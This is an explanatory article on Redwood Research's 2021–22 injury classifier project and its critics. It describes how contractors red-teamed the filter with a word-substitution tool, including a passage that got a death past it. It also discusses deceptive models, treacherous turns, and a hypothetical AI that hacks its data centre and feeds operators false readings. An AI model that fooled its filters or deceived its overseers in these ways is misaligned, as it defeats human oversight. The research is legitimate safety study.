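# How Redwood Research's injury classifier project was received and criticised

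## What did the project do, and did it make the classifier robust?

The injury classifier project was a machine-learning experiment that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, California, ran in 2021 and 2022. Redwood wanted a system that could continue any story it was given and never write a continuation in which someone gets hurt. The fictional injuries stood in for acts that a powerful AI system must not commit even once, and Redwood wanted to know whether adversarial training, a familiar technique, could make such failures extremely rare. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) calls this goal high-stakes reliability, which means avoiding even a single catastrophic failure in deployment rather than doing well on average.

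The generator, a language model that Redwood had trained further on fan fiction, took three sentences of a story (the prompt) and generated one more (the continuation). The injury classifier, a much smaller language model, then scored how likely the continuation was to introduce an injury. If the score was above a set threshold, the system discarded the sentence and the generator generated another, up to a hundred times. An injury was any new harm to a person or animal at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death, and it counted if the most natural reading of the text implied it. No program can check this definition, so Redwood paid contractors to label passages by hand. The classifier's false negative rate is the share of injurious continuations that it lets through.

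In adversarial training, researchers find inputs on which a model fails, add them to its training data, and repeat. An adversarial example is an input that someone creates or searches for to make a model fail. In this project, it was an injurious passage that the classifier labelled safe. A threat model defines what an attacker may do. Academic work usually adopts a narrow one, such as letting the attacker alter a given picture only so slightly that a person sees no difference. Redwood's attackers could submit any text, so the examples they found are called unrestricted adversarial examples.

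Redwood attacked the classifier in three ways. First, contractors wrote passages with only the classifier's score to guide them, which produced 1,492 labelled passages for training. Redwood then used GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, to paraphrase such passages automatically, which added another 12,514. Finally, contractors edited injurious passages using a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested substitutes, ranked by how much each would lower it. These tool-assisted rewrites added 4,904.

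Redwood announced the project in September 2021. At the time, it also planned to train the generator to avoid describing injuries, but it later dropped that step. It reported results in May 2022 and published a retrospective on 17 September 2022. The final paper appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in late 2022.

### Reliability on ordinary stories

Most of the system's reliability came from the classifier's threshold rather than from adversarial training. Redwood set the threshold as low as it could without spoiling the stories, at about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. A threshold this low misses few injuries but causes many false alarms. Ziegler and colleagues found that it rejected about 25% of harmless continuations and, in use, 50 to 60% of everything the generator proposed. Human raters saw little loss of quality. They preferred the filtered continuation to an unfiltered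 one 49.2 to 49.6% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss.

In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Filan (2022) raised the point that a story can go many ways equally well, and that the same caution would probably reduce quality more on a task with fewer good answers. Ziegler, who led the work, agreed.

To measure reliability, Redwood collected 100,033 new passages, of which contractors labelled 2,447, or 2.4%, as injurious. The fully trained classifier missed two of these, an overall failure rate of about 0.002%, or one passage in 50,000. An unfiltered generator's rate of 2.4% is roughly a thousand times higher.

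But the baseline classifier, which had trained on no adversarial examples at all, also missed two. Ziegler and colleagues give these figures for the four classifiers they compared, each trained with the data from one more attack than the last:

| Classifier | Misses among 2,447 injurious items | Estimated failure rate after filtering | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 0.0030% | 0 to 0.0070% |
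| With unaided attacks | 3 | 0.0049% | 0 to 0.0100% |
| With paraphrases as well | 2 | 0.0034% | 0 to 0.0080% |
| With tool-assisted rewrites as well | 2 | 0.0022% | 0 to 0.0056% |

The May report rounded the first and last classifiers' failure rates to 0.003% and 0.002%. Both classifiers missed two items, so the apparent improvement of a third comes from how the items were weighted. When a prompt often leads the generator to describe injuries, the system draws many continuations before the classifier accepts one, and each draw is another chance for it to miss an injury. Redwood therefore gave each accepted test item the weight 1/p, where p is the share of continuations of its prompt that the classifier accepts. An item whose prompt yields one acceptable continuation in twenty has a weight of 20. The failure rate is the total weight of the missed injuries divided by the total weight of all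 accepted items. With only two misses, the estimate depends almost entirely on which prompts they followed.

The intervals in the table overlap nearly completely, and Ziegler and colleagues think they are too narrow, because the sample may well have missed a few rare failures with large weights. The raw counts are also inconclusive, since an observed count of two is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true average anywhere from about a quarter to about seven. This test might easily have come out the same whether adversarial training had halved the real failure rate or doubled it. The NeurIPS version of the paper puts the raw counts in its main table and the weighted rates in an appendix, which seems better.

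Four passages fooled at least one of the classifiers, and Redwood's researchers judged one of them to be clearly injurious. Both the baseline and the final classifier missed a remark about someone's "past life", which technically implies a death. The baseline also missed a plain mention of a character who had died. The final classifier caught that mention but missed a greeting to a man who hadn't looked so good last time, and who might only have been drunk.

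Raising the threshold gives somewhat better evidence than the counts because it produces more misses to compare, and Redwood still saw no meaningful difference between the classifiers. Ziegler, who posts on the alignment forums as dmz, pointed to this result when a commenter suggested that a task with a higher threshold would have made progress easier to see. Adversarial training therefore did not damage performance on ordinary stories, but it had no detectable benefit there either. Ziegler told Filan that this was "not that surprising" in hindsight.

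### Resistance to attack

Adversarial training roughly doubled the average time contractors needed to fool the classifier, with or without the rewriting tool. With the tool, they took 13 minutes to find an adversarial example against the baseline and 26 minutes against the final classifier. Without it, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44, though these figures are less precise, with a 95% interval of 31 to 67 minutes for the final classifier. Ziegler and colleagues rotated the contractors among classifiers from day to day without telling them which one they were attacking, and had other contractors confirm that each tool-assisted rewrite contained an injury.

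The final classifier also caught most of the passages that had fooled earlier classifiers, while passages written to fool it worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of its remaining weaknesses were ones they shared. The successful attacks seemed milder, too. A researcher rated ten passages per classifier for how blatant the injury was, without knowing which classifier each had fooled, and the ratings tended to fall with more adversarial training. The worst passage to get past the baseline described a lost hand, while the worst to get past the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died earlier.

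Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was not persuaded, and asked in a comment on the May report, "did this whole thing actually work?" Habryka argued that cutting the failure rate on random samples had always looked likely to succeed, and that the outcome that mattered was how much effort a human needs to find a counterexample. That effort had only doubled. Habryka had hoped for an increase of many orders of magnitude, enough to make the search impossible for an unassisted person and very hard even for someone with tools for looking inside the model. Habryka thought several doublings might add up to a safety guarantee, but that the first was probably much easier than later ones.

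Ziegler, replying as dmz, conceded much of this, writing "100% was hoping for more" and agreeing that there was a long way to go. But Ziegler argued that the classifier was still quite robust by the standards of machine learning, where almost any model breaks at once. Ziegler guessed that an unaided person would need at least several hours to find a crisp failure, though nobody had tried it on the final classifier. Ziegler also thought the team had made more progress on attack than on defence, with a tool that sped up attackers perhaps tenfold, and that the model's size had held the defence back, since 4,900 labelled rewrites are not many for a model of 304 million parameters to learn from.

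Habryka's standard is close to the one Redwood had set for itself. The 2021 announcement described a classifier so good that no one could find prompts with a noticeable chance of producing an injury, and a classifier that a contractor could fool in 44 minutes falls far short of that. In Redwood's favour, the contractors had an easier job than the goal assumed, because they could write the continuation as well as the prompt. The 2021 goal concerned only continuations that the generator itself would produce.

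The tenfold figure did not hold for the attacks that contractors were finding. It matches an informal trial in an early version of the paper, in which one contractor produced a successful attack every 20 minutes with the tool and only one in three and a half hours without it. The May report described a larger gain, this time over random sampling. At a failure rate of 0.003%, someone sampling at random must label about 30,000 passages to find one failure of the baseline, which costs about $10,000. A contractor with the tool found one in 13 minutes, for about $8, and Redwood called this about 1000 times cheaper.

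A commenter objected that the comparison was unfair, since contractors without the tool would also find failures at a far higher rate than 0.003%. dmz replied "That's right" and described a new head-to-head test, the source of the 20- and 44-minute figures. By those figures, the tool made contractors about 1.5 times as fast against the baseline and 1.7 times as fast against the final classifier, which Redwood rounds to two. At the same rate of pay, 20 unaided minutes come to about $12, so nearly all of the thousandfold saving came from having a person search deliberately rather than from the tool.

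Redwood still believed that the tool helped more with blatant failures than with the weak ones contractors tended to submit. The researchers based this belief on their own experience of using the tool and did not time themselves with and without it.

### The September retrospective

After the paper came out, the team attacked its own classifier. Nate Thomas, a co-author, used the rewriting tool to build a passage in which a man kneels quietly among flowers with the woman he loves. The continuation begins "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly" and goes on to a shouted list of patrol boats and night-time spying. *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022) reports that the classifier gave this a 0.10% probability of being injurious, well under the threshold, and that the search took around 40 minutes. The final paper's appendix includes a similar example in which the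 man's heart explodes, which a researcher found after about an hour.

These examples seriously weaken the finding that attacks on the final classifier were milder. A researcher with the same tool as the contractors but different habits got an unmistakable death past the classifier in less than an hour, so its failures were not limited to the indirect and ambiguous injuries the contractors had found. Redwood could learn something about how contractors work from the mildness of their attacks, but much less about the classifier's limits.

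Quintin Pope, commenting on the retrospective, tried the exploding-eyes passage on GPT-3. It answered incorrectly when asked directly whether the text contained violence or injury, but correctly when prompted to go through the text sentence by sentence. Thomas replied that it was unsurprising for a different model to succeed, since the attack had targeted Redwood's classifier, and that the relevant test was how easily someone could find a failure by attacking the new model with the same tools. Pope responded that GPT-3 had also failed without the step-by-step reasoning, so the reasoning had made the difference, but agreed that it would be interesting to see how well such a classifier withstood an attack aimed at it.

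A second follow-up tested whether the classifier had learned its adversarial training data and found that it mostly had not. With the cut-off at 0.5 instead of the conservative threshold, the classifier marked more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites in the validation set (passages held back from training) as safe. Yet most such rewrites in the training set were injurious (79% according to dmz, 62% according to the table in the paper). Redwood's explanation was that small models could not learn much from roughly 6,000 adversarial examples.

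Redwood came to suspect that the classifier had become harder to attack because it had learned to detect signs of the word-substitution tool that contractors used to edit passages. Passages edited this way read oddly, and a classifier can learn to score odd prose higher without getting better at recognising injuries elsewhere. The failure to fit the data is consistent with this suspicion. The classifier only has to score a rewrite above 0.002 to block it, so slightly higher scores for all strange prose would be enough, whereas recognising what happens in the passage should push the score far higher. The suspicion would also explain the final classifier's success against passages aimed at its predecessors, since those passages were all made with the same tool. Redwood ran no experiment to separate this explanation from real robustness, so how much of the doubling was real robustness is still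 unknown.

The team attributed much of the trouble to its own choices. It had told contractors to get the score as low as possible while keeping the passage injurious, so they wrote borderline injuries, and the classifier never trained on the worst kind of failure. The team had also updated the model only once while collecting tool-assisted rewrites, so contractors could keep reusing any trick that worked. Ziegler told Filan that the contractors had relied on a handful of strategies and that others almost certainly existed. dmz argued that if the team had collected the rewrites in many small batches and retrained the model after each, the classifier would have learned to reject anything recognisably adversarial, and contractors would have had to write attacks that looked like ordinary stories. An early version of the paper adds that Redwood accepted any attack that scored below 0.05 while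 gathering training data, a threshold about 25 times looser than the final one, and that these easier attacks may not have resembled the failures that mattered.

Redwood also blamed the task, on which a model could fail simply by misunderstanding a sentence, and proposed to change it.

Because of these mistakes, the team declined to call the project a negative result about adversarial training. It took the outcome as evidence that robustness will not come easily to people who make lots of mistakes, and as weak evidence about what better execution might achieve. That reading is fair, since the model barely absorbed its training data, but it also means the experiment could not have provided strong evidence against the method. Rubi Hudson, another commenter, asked why Redwood was stopping just as it had worked out what to fix. dmz answered that the fixes would amount to starting over, and that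 the team would learn faster from simpler tasks that a computer can check.

In its retrospective, the team wrote that "we did not produce a classifier that was actually adversarially robust". It said that the tone of the May report had been too positive, that it regretted giving a misleading impression of how much it had accomplished, and that it had added a notice to the top of the old post. Nathan Helm-Burger thought this self-criticism went too far and was unfair to what the project had achieved, because an unfinished task has not necessarily failed.

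In a later review of LessWrong's posts from 2022, Habryka wrote that the classifier had been a reasonable thing to work towards. Habryka called the retrospective "great" because its authors had not doubled down on presenting their research in a positive light. Habryka also had the impression that Redwood had changed its views deeply after that first report and had not made a similar error since.

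## Could an injury filter teach anything about aligning advanced AI?

Redwood was interested in filtering fictional injuries only because the task might resemble a problem that AI developers will face later, as co-founder Buck Shlegeris explained in *Redwood Research's current project* (2021). Suppose a developer has a very powerful system and wants it never to do one particular thing, such as deceive its creators or kill everyone. The developer also has a slow but trusted check for whether the system would do that thing on a given input. The check might be a person who studies the output, or a longer deliberation with help from AI. Running it on every output would take too long, so the developer trains a faster classifier to imitate it. The classifier may reject many harmless outputs, but it must never pass a dangerous one. Finally, the developer trains the system until it behaves safely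 everywhere without the filter.

In Redwood's version, the generator stood for the powerful system, an injury for the forbidden act, the contractors for the slow check and the injury classifier for the fast one. Training the generator would have completed the analogy, but by May 2022 the team had decided that this step would mainly save computing time. It reasoned that ordinary training could make the generator 99.9% reliable, and a filter built into the same model would then have to reject only about one sentence in a thousand. The team later added a note to its May report saying that it no longer fully stood by this reasoning.

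Shlegeris did not expect the methods to carry over unchanged, because the full-scale problem would bring new difficulties and need techniques that 2021 models were not capable enough to support. But early methods might develop into later ones, or at least serve as a baseline for them. Shlegeris also wanted researchers to be able to enforce worst-case guarantees on the best models available at every stage, so that they would only have to update their methods as models improved.

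### Deceptive models

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who suggested the project and sat on Redwood's board, connected it to deception in *Why I'm excited about Redwood Research's current project*. He saw two main sources of risk. An AI's plans may be so sophisticated that people cannot recognise a terrible one until it is too late, or an AI may behave well while people can still correct it and turn on them once they cannot, which alignment researchers call a treacherous turn. Adversarial training might prevent a treacherous turn. Developers simulate situations in which the AI seems able to seize power, see whether it tries, and train it not to. This works only if someone can recognise the bad behaviour, and Redwood avoided that difficulty by choosing a harm that contractors could spot by reading.

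Christiano thought that searching for obvious injuries the classifier misses was a surprisingly good stand-in for searching for inputs on which a system deliberately kills everyone. In both cases the task should be very easy for the model, yet ordinary training leaves rare failures. The main difference was that Redwood's model failed by accident, whereas a deceptive one would behave well until it had an opportunity to do harm. Christiano guessed that this made the project about half as useful, rather than a hundredth as useful, but he gave no calculation and warned readers of a possible bias in Redwood's favour.

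In the interview with Filan, Ziegler loosely matched the project's two measurements to two things a deceptive model might do. It might wait to misbehave until it saw a clear sign that training was over. The contractors' attacks test for something like this, because they give the classifier text unlike what it normally sees. Or it might misbehave at random, so rarely that testers would probably never see it but often enough that it would probably happen somewhere in a large deployment. The failure rate on ordinary stories corresponds to this. Ziegler also cited the risk of deception to justify letting contractors write continuations that the generator would never normally produce. A deceptive generator could deliberately write strange text, so Redwood needed to know how hard it would be to sneak an injury past the filter.

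Filan pointed out that a model might instead steer events, step by step, into a situation nobody had tested, and fail only there. Ziegler agreed this was plausible, but thought the steering would itself be unacceptable behaviour that overseers should catch. When Filan suggested at least letting the generator write several sentences in a row, Ziegler expected the stories to become peaceful and rather boring. He was probably right, which also suggests how little Redwood's generator resembled the model Filan described, since it had no reason to steer events anywhere.

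Redwood was more cautious about its method than about its task. Adversarial training needs an input that triggers the failure, and for some failures nobody can make one. The May report gave the contrived example of a model that misbehaves only when it sees a valid Bitcoin blockchain, the currency's public ledger, long enough to suggest that the year is 2030. An attacker might discover this rule but lack the computing power to forge the ledger. Redwood therefore thought that plain adversarial training might deal with deception only with some luck in how training shapes a model. It had more hope for relaxed adversarial training, in which the attacker supplies a description or internal representation of the situation instead of a real input. The injury project did not test this technique, which Redwood considered the most relevant to deceptive models.

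### Failures of understanding

A classifier can let an injury through because it misinterprets the story, a problem Shlegeris saw from the start. In one passage from *Redwood Research's current project*, a character called Fil faces priests with deadly spells, and the continuation reads "A few did. And they were successful." Presumably Fil is hurt. Some of Redwood's classifiers passed this continuation, and Shlegeris suspected that they had failed to infer what the priests had succeeded at.

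To check, Shlegeris had several generative models continue the whole passage. A smaller version of GPT-3 and Redwood's own generator continued as if nothing bad had happened to Fil, while the largest GPT-3's continuation reflected the harm to him. Shlegeris therefore did not count the passage as an egregious failure. Another passage, in which the narrator shoots at a man with "the effect that you'd expect", looked worse because the generator's next sentences implied that it had understood what happened.

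Shlegeris was unsure about this exemption. It required a rule for how often a model must go on to mention the injury before it counted as having understood, and he did not know where to set the threshold. There was also a case for the opposite policy, since a cautious classifier ought to reject whatever it does not understand, and learning how to make a model reveal its confusion would be useful research too. In the published results, the contractors' labels decided what counted as an injury, and Ziegler told Filan that they had included even quite ambiguous cases. This made sense for training but filled the evaluation with borderline cases. A reader who had taught English as a foreign language noticed that the mistakes in the announcement resembled those of nearly fluent learners, who lose track of what a pronoun refers to or miss what a verb implies.

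By September 2022 the team regarded this as a flaw in the task. Even a model trying its best would sometimes fail, so dmz wrote that the obvious ways to improve the results, such as using a much bigger model, "would not have taught us much about alignment". dmz wanted to study competent failures, in which the model understands that the outcome is bad. For example, an AI might hack the data centre it runs in and feed its operators false readings. No system does that by accident, and one capable of it should also be able to refrain, given the right incentives. The team called this one of its core reasons for optimism about alignment. Kay Kozaronek asked under the post what the right incentives would be, and nobody answered. The answer matters because a system that knows an act is forbidden might learn to avoid it only when it expects someone to notice.

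dmz proposed two changes to the project. Redwood could have counted only injuries that the continuation describes vividly, and it could have trained the generator itself as the final product instead of a classifier. A very weak generator would then almost never fail, since vivid descriptions of injuries rarely arise by chance. A generator able to write one would have learned something about such descriptions, and should be able to use that knowledge to avoid them.

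The narrower definition would not have been enough by itself. The classifier passed a description of a man's eyes exploding, which is a clear and vivid injury. Ziegler had already conceded to Filan that a narrow definition "wouldn't quite meet the bar", because the failures still would not have to be coherent or deliberate. A narrower definition would still have improved the measurements. Ziegler wished the team had tested the classifier on a strict set of clear injuries and trained it on a wider set around them, to give it a safety margin.

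Training the generator itself to avoid injuries would have changed more. In the original design, a small classifier filters a larger generator's output, so it can miss an injury that depends on something only the generator can model. Using a single model removes that mismatch. Attackers would also control only the prompt, so a bizarre continuation would matter only if the generator wrote it. But training would still require some way to judge the generator's sentences. The 2021 plan used the classifier for this, and a generator rewarded by a flawed classifier could learn to write the injuries that the classifier misses.

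A deeper difficulty is that a generator can write a stabbing without having a goal that conflicts with what its trainers want. It is imitating fiction, where stabbings are common, and that only takes skill. The proposal would probably have stopped Redwood from mistaking a lack of ability for misalignment, but not have addressed Christiano's distinction between honest mistakes and patient deception. dmz did not promise that the new task would work out as neatly as the argument suggested, and Redwood turned to simpler tasks without trying it.

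### Would a larger model already have the right concept?

Quintin Pope's trial with GPT-3 does not fit neatly into either kind of failure. GPT-3 caught the exploding eyes only when it went sentence by sentence, so it evidently could recognise the injury, but whether it did so depended on the prompt. In the comments on dmz's retrospective, Pope reported that the more usual instruction to "think step by step" often produced confused reasoning, in one case a list of questions about violence followed by the wrong answer. Pope also found that step-by-step reasoning made GPT-3 better at resisting prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction inside text that the model is meant to process, such as a sentence to translate.

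Nobody in the discussion ran the test that Nate Thomas considered relevant, an attack aimed at GPT-3 itself. Pope saw that this would be awkward because Redwood's rewriting tool relied on a continuous score, whereas GPT-3's reasoning ended in a yes or no. There was also no obvious way to set a conservative threshold. Pope suggested running the reasoning several times and rejecting the passage if enough runs found violence, but matching the precision of Redwood's 0.002 cut-off would take about 500 runs per sentence. Sam Marks suggested giving the passage and the written reasoning to a trained classifier, which would again produce a score. Thomas's test is the right one for robustness. Pope's trial is evidence about GPT-3's knowledge, but it has no bearing on how long a reasoning classifier would withstand a determined attacker.

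Other readers wondered whether a larger model would need adversarial training at all. One commenter on the May report proposed replacing the classifier with GPT-3 and training it only on the original labelled stories. The commenter saw this as a test of the natural abstractions hypothesis, the idea that different learning systems tend to learn the same basic concepts that people use. If the hypothesis held, the larger model should do much better on every type of adversarial example; otherwise, its concept of violence would still be alien and the attacks would still work. A member of Redwood's team doubted a strong version of the hypothesis but guessed that GPT-3 would do quite a bit better, and was interested in trying it. Another reader later asked whether Redwood planned to repeat the work with newer, larger models, and got no reply.

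A similar argument had followed the 2021 announcement. One commenter recommended looking inside the generator for a single feature that represented violence, and thought a model without one was probably too stupid to be useful for studying alignment. Shlegeris answered that the target was injury, not violence, and that the dangerous cases were those that would not activate such a feature. The model did not seem to treat someone dropping a baby as a problem, probably because it did not count this as an injury. He suspected the model might have something like twenty separate concepts of violence, and that training had to find each of them.

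Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and usually a severe critic of alignment experiments, was interested in the project for a related reason. Researchers might apply the trained classifier to unfamiliar material and find out what it had learned instead of "nonviolence". Yudkowsky expected this to teach researchers about only small parts of the real problem, since nothing analogous to the whole problem would be available until very late.

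These readers and dmz disagreed in effect about what counts as alignment research. If GPT-3 had resisted every known attack after training on ordinary examples alone, the retrospective's reasoning implies that this would mostly have been a gain in capability. But it would have been quite relevant to someone who worries about whether people can convey a concept to an AI accurately and with little effort. Redwood's objection to bigger models is convincing if the aim is to study deliberate misbehaviour, but much less so if it is to learn how models represent human concepts.

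### Two hard goals at once

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commented on the project in response to a later critique of Redwood. He thought it had combined two ambitious goals, withstanding unrestricted attacks and preventing a harm that only people could define. Most academic work avoids both by using narrow threat models. Steinhardt found both goals interesting but recalled that Redwood cared mainly about unrestricted attacks and had included human-defined harm somewhat arbitrarily. He thought it would have been better to study unrestricted attacks in the simplest possible setting first. He added that the NeurIPS reviewers seemed to like the human-defined harm most, so the goal Redwood cared less about contributed more to the paper's academic success.

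In the interview with Filan, Ziegler gave the best defence of using human judgement. He argued that alignment researchers must eventually confront harms that nobody can specify formally. If an experiment uses a harm that a program can recognise, researchers may come to rely on shortcuts that will not exist in reality, such as consulting the checker an enormous number of times. Ziegler thought an experiment can resemble the future problem in many ways, and that researchers have to choose which to keep.

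"Arbitrarily" therefore seems too strong. A slow check, possibly a human one, was central to the analogy in the 2021 announcement, and Christiano considered the classifier step particularly hard because it lacked a precise specification and depended on expensive oversight. But Steinhardt's point about the order of work still holds. The need for human labels limited the amount of adversarial data and ruled out most automated attacks, because a person had to confirm that each altered passage still described an injury. As Ziegler explained, if another model could have confirmed this reliably, Redwood should have used that model as the classifier.

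Redwood's next experiments followed Steinhardt's advice and used simple harms that a program could check. Steinhardt, who advised on them, reported that the team stopped after several months with less progress than it wanted. Relying on a human definition of harm had made the injury project slower and harder to interpret, but unrestricted attacks were evidently hard to handle even when a program could check for harm.

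### Scott Alexander's reading

Scott Alexander introduced the project to a wider public in *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Alex Rider is the hero of most of the fan fiction Redwood used to train its generator. Alexander described two ways training by example can go wrong. An AI may be too stupid to realise that selling food containing arsenic kills people. Or it may understand the world well but learn the wrong category. If none of its training examples involved children, for instance, it might learn only that it should not murder adults. Alexander expected stupidity to disappear as AI improved, and presented Redwood's project as a direct test of whether AIs learn the right categories.

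The results can support little of that reading. In one adversarial example that Alexander quotes, a crate will crush Jackie's legs unless she presses a button before a timer runs out, and the continuation states only that the timer ran out. Alexander attributed the classifier's miss to stupidity and allowed that the whole project might have been a failure of capability. The classifier had also barely fitted its adversarial examples, so the experiment could not show how many examples it takes to teach a category.

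The exploding eyes example is better evidence for Alexander's view. The final classifier caught nearly every injury in ordinary stories, so it could recognise a plain statement that someone had died, but a romantic opening and a string of irrelevant words still misled it. That looks more like fragility than a coherent but mistaken category such as "adults only".

Alexander also wrote as though the training had made the generator nonviolent, but Redwood had trained only the separate classifier. In one demonstration, the only continuation to pass the filter was an author's note, and Alexander suggested that the generator had discovered such notes as a workaround. The generator could not have learned this, because it never received feedback from the filter. The demonstration was also more lenient than the system in the paper. Alexander disguised a nuclear explosion well enough to score 0.75%,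 just under the demonstration's limit of 0.8% but well above the paper's limit of about 0.2%.

Alexander is more convincing about what a perfect filter would have left unsolved. A journalist who asks a general running for president whether he will become a dictator learns only what the general says. An AI's written answer about what it would do with a nuclear arsenal may likewise differ from what it would do if it commanded one, and researchers can't put it in command thousands of times to test this. Alexander concluded that they would need tools to make an AI believe it was in such a situation, which is close to what Redwood hoped for from relaxed adversarial training. They would also need a way to tell whether the AI was honest about its reasons, and a classifier that could sort its actions into good and bad without error, which is the only one of these needs that a perfect injury filter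 would have been a step towards meeting.

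## Should Redwood have expected to fail?

In March 2023, six months after Redwood's retrospective, a group of critics writing as Omega called the failure of the injury project "wholly unsurprising" in a long assessment of Redwood on the Effective Altruism Forum. The group included two technical AI safety researchers, one with more than four years' experience. The critics stayed anonymous because they thought signing would be professionally unwise, and they showed Redwood a draft before publishing.

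Omega pointed out that hundreds or perhaps thousands of researchers had spent nearly a decade trying to make models withstand adversarial examples, with little success. They cited RobustBench, a public leaderboard for such defences. One of its tests has models sort photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, into categories. At the time, the best defended model got fewer than half the pictures right once an attacker could make a barely perceptible change to each. Redwood's attackers could submit any text, and Omega saw almost no progress against unrestricted adversarial examples even for images. They allowed that text might be easier to defend in some respects, but doubted this would be enough because so many attacks on text models were already known. Without a major new insight, they would have expected the project to fail.

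The general point is sound, because an attacker who may submit anything may also submit a slightly altered version of something ordinary, so the broader threat model cannot be easier to defend against. The ImageNet figure is harder to apply. It counts every wrong label, whereas Redwood cared about one kind of mistake and was willing to reject a quarter of harmless continuations to avoid it. Attackers of image models can also adjust thousands of pixels automatically, while Redwood's contractors had to change words and keep the injury recognisable. Redwood could not have used the figure to predict how long its classifier would resist attack, but the record behind the figure did suggest that a determined person would get an injury past it.

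Omega also quoted Redwood's admission that the system still failed on randomly sampled stories. Research on adversarial attacks has little bearing on those failures, since nobody had chosen the stories to make the system fail.

Omega made this forecast after the result was known. But the top score on a leaderboard seldom goes down, so the outlook was presumably no better when Redwood began in 2021. One commenter suggested why the team might still have been hopeful. The commenter understood that Redwood meant to eliminate only competent failures, and would have accepted a miss on a line like "his mitochondria were liberated", which implies harm only to someone who knows enough biology. That narrower goal might have been feasible even if general robustness was not. The commenter conceded that the distinction had not been very clear in practice.

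### Would experts have helped?

Omega thought that a more thorough literature review and conversations with robustness researchers could have saved Redwood considerable time and money. They also wanted Redwood to hire senior machine-learning researchers. Redwood's most experienced machine-learning researcher had spent four years at OpenAI, which Omega considered comparable to having just finished a PhD, and Christiano and Steinhardt only advised part-time. Omega estimated that a senior researcher would cost $200,000 to $300,000, which was small compared with the roughly $14 million Redwood had received for its own operations.

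Redwood had some machine-learning experience. Ziegler had been an engineer on OpenAI's alignment team before leading the project, as Filan mentions when introducing him. One commenter also found the advice hard to act on, because senior researchers are among the scarcest resources in alignment.

Steinhardt defended Buck Shlegeris, whose limited research background Omega had singled out. He rated Shlegeris a stronger researcher than most people with machine-learning PhDs, which led some of Omega's contributors to revise their opinion. But Steinhardt was praising Shlegeris's conceptual ability. He thought Shlegeris was weaker than those PhDs at empirical work and would do best alongside a good experimentalist or after gaining more experience. This partly supports Omega's criticism, because the injury project was empirical.

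### Hindsight and speed

Steinhardt's main objection was that Omega's method would make any ambitious research programme look bad, especially early on. He argued that anyone can explain afterwards why a failed project was bound to fail. People had advised him against many of his most successful projects because they expected him to fail, and if he had, they could have written a critique much like Omega's. He granted that a randomly chosen machine-learning researcher would have called Redwood's problem infeasible, but he would not have taken that as a reason to avoid it.

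Steinhardt accepted that a pessimistic forecast was available in advance, and disputed only whether it should have stopped anyone. He seems right about that, because a project with poor odds can be worth trying if success would be valuable enough. But the argument is much stronger when failure takes little time, and Steinhardt himself thought that Redwood, though it had picked an interesting problem, could have realised much more quickly that its particular approaches were unlikely to work. It might then have found better ones, or moved sooner to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

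He thought Redwood was similarly slow with the simpler follow-up experiments. It dropped them after several months of disappointing progress, but he thought one or two months should have been enough to decide. He attributed some of the delay to unfamiliarity with the literature. At one point the team was stuck for a few weeks on what he called a "gradient hacking issue", which was equivalent to a standard problem. He probably meant the well-known problem that a model can seem robust only because the gradients an attack follows are misleading.

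Those lost weeks are the best evidence for Omega's literature review, because someone who was there identified a specific delay that more reading might have prevented. They also suggest that part-time advice was not enough, since the team got stuck while Steinhardt was advising it. The disappointing progress is some evidence that Redwood's training mistakes were not the only cause of the original failure. That evidence is thin, though, because Steinhardt described the experiments in a few sentences and gave no results.

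Omega replied that they agreed with Steinhardt about ambitious research and had not meant to fault the choice of problem, and they amended their post to say so. They now wrote that their main concern was that more background research might have given Redwood a novel approach, and they added Steinhardt's point that the team could have changed course sooner. They also acknowledged that researchers who read more before starting may dismiss ideas too easily, and so experiment and learn less.

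The clarification is not quite consistent. In the same reply, Omega blamed Redwood's decision to focus on an unusually challenging threat model, which was a large part of the problem Redwood had chosen. Perhaps they meant that nobody should take on such a problem without a new idea. But by their own account, the field had gone almost a decade without finding a defence that worked, so its papers probably would not have supplied that idea. Reading them would more likely have shown Redwood which approaches to abandon early. If so, Omega and Steinhardt were recommending nearly the same thing.

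Shlegeris has since come close to it too. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, recorded with Greenblatt, he said that the project "went kind of surprisingly badly". He wished Redwood had assumed it would be bad at its first machine-learning paper of this kind and had started with something that took a month and produced a tangible result. Instead, the project occupied everyone at Redwood at first, perhaps six people, and a growing technical staff for about six months, before shrinking to a team of four. In late 2021, Redwood decided that the work had gone pretty well and made adversarial training one of its two main research directions. Shlegeris now thinks that verdict was perhaps premature. His account fits Steinhardt's diagnosis better than Omega's original one, because whatever warnings the team had or hadn't read, it also had its own results and judged them too kindly.

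### Adversarial data for text models

Dan Hendrycks, a robustness researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, thought Omega had picked the wrong comparison. In his view, Redwood's project was closer to work in which people collect text that fools a model than to defences for image classifiers. Researchers at Meta and elsewhere had been doing this work before Redwood started, and Hendrycks pointed to Adversarial NLI, a dataset for testing whether models can reason about what a text implies. Another commenter added Dynabench, a Meta platform on which people try to fool current models.

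Stanford course material describes how researchers used Dynabench to build a dataset for classifying whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative opinion. They started with a model trained on existing sentiment data, much of it product reviews, and used it to find naturally occurring sentences likely to be difficult. People checked the labels, and the researchers trained a second model with these sentences added. Crowd workers on Dynabench then wrote new sentences to fool the second model, which people also validated.

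Adversarial NLI used a similar loop. A writer saw a short passage and wrote a statement that the passage supported, contradicted or left open, trying to make the model misjudge which it was. Other people confirmed the right answer. The researchers then trained a stronger model, partly on the new examples, and writers attacked that one.

Redwood's unaided contractors did much the same thing. The main difference was that Redwood accepted false alarms to avoid misses, whereas a sentiment model should be right as often as possible, and calling a good review bad is as much a mistake as the reverse. Redwood also gave its contractors a rewriting tool, although Shlegeris has said that an earlier paper had already demonstrated its method of highlighting influential words. Hendrycks agreed that the project did not duplicate earlier work. As he remembered it, Redwood had started from an easier task,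 which gave it "an extra nine of reliability" (99.99% instead of 99.9%, for example), and had pursued it more thoroughly.

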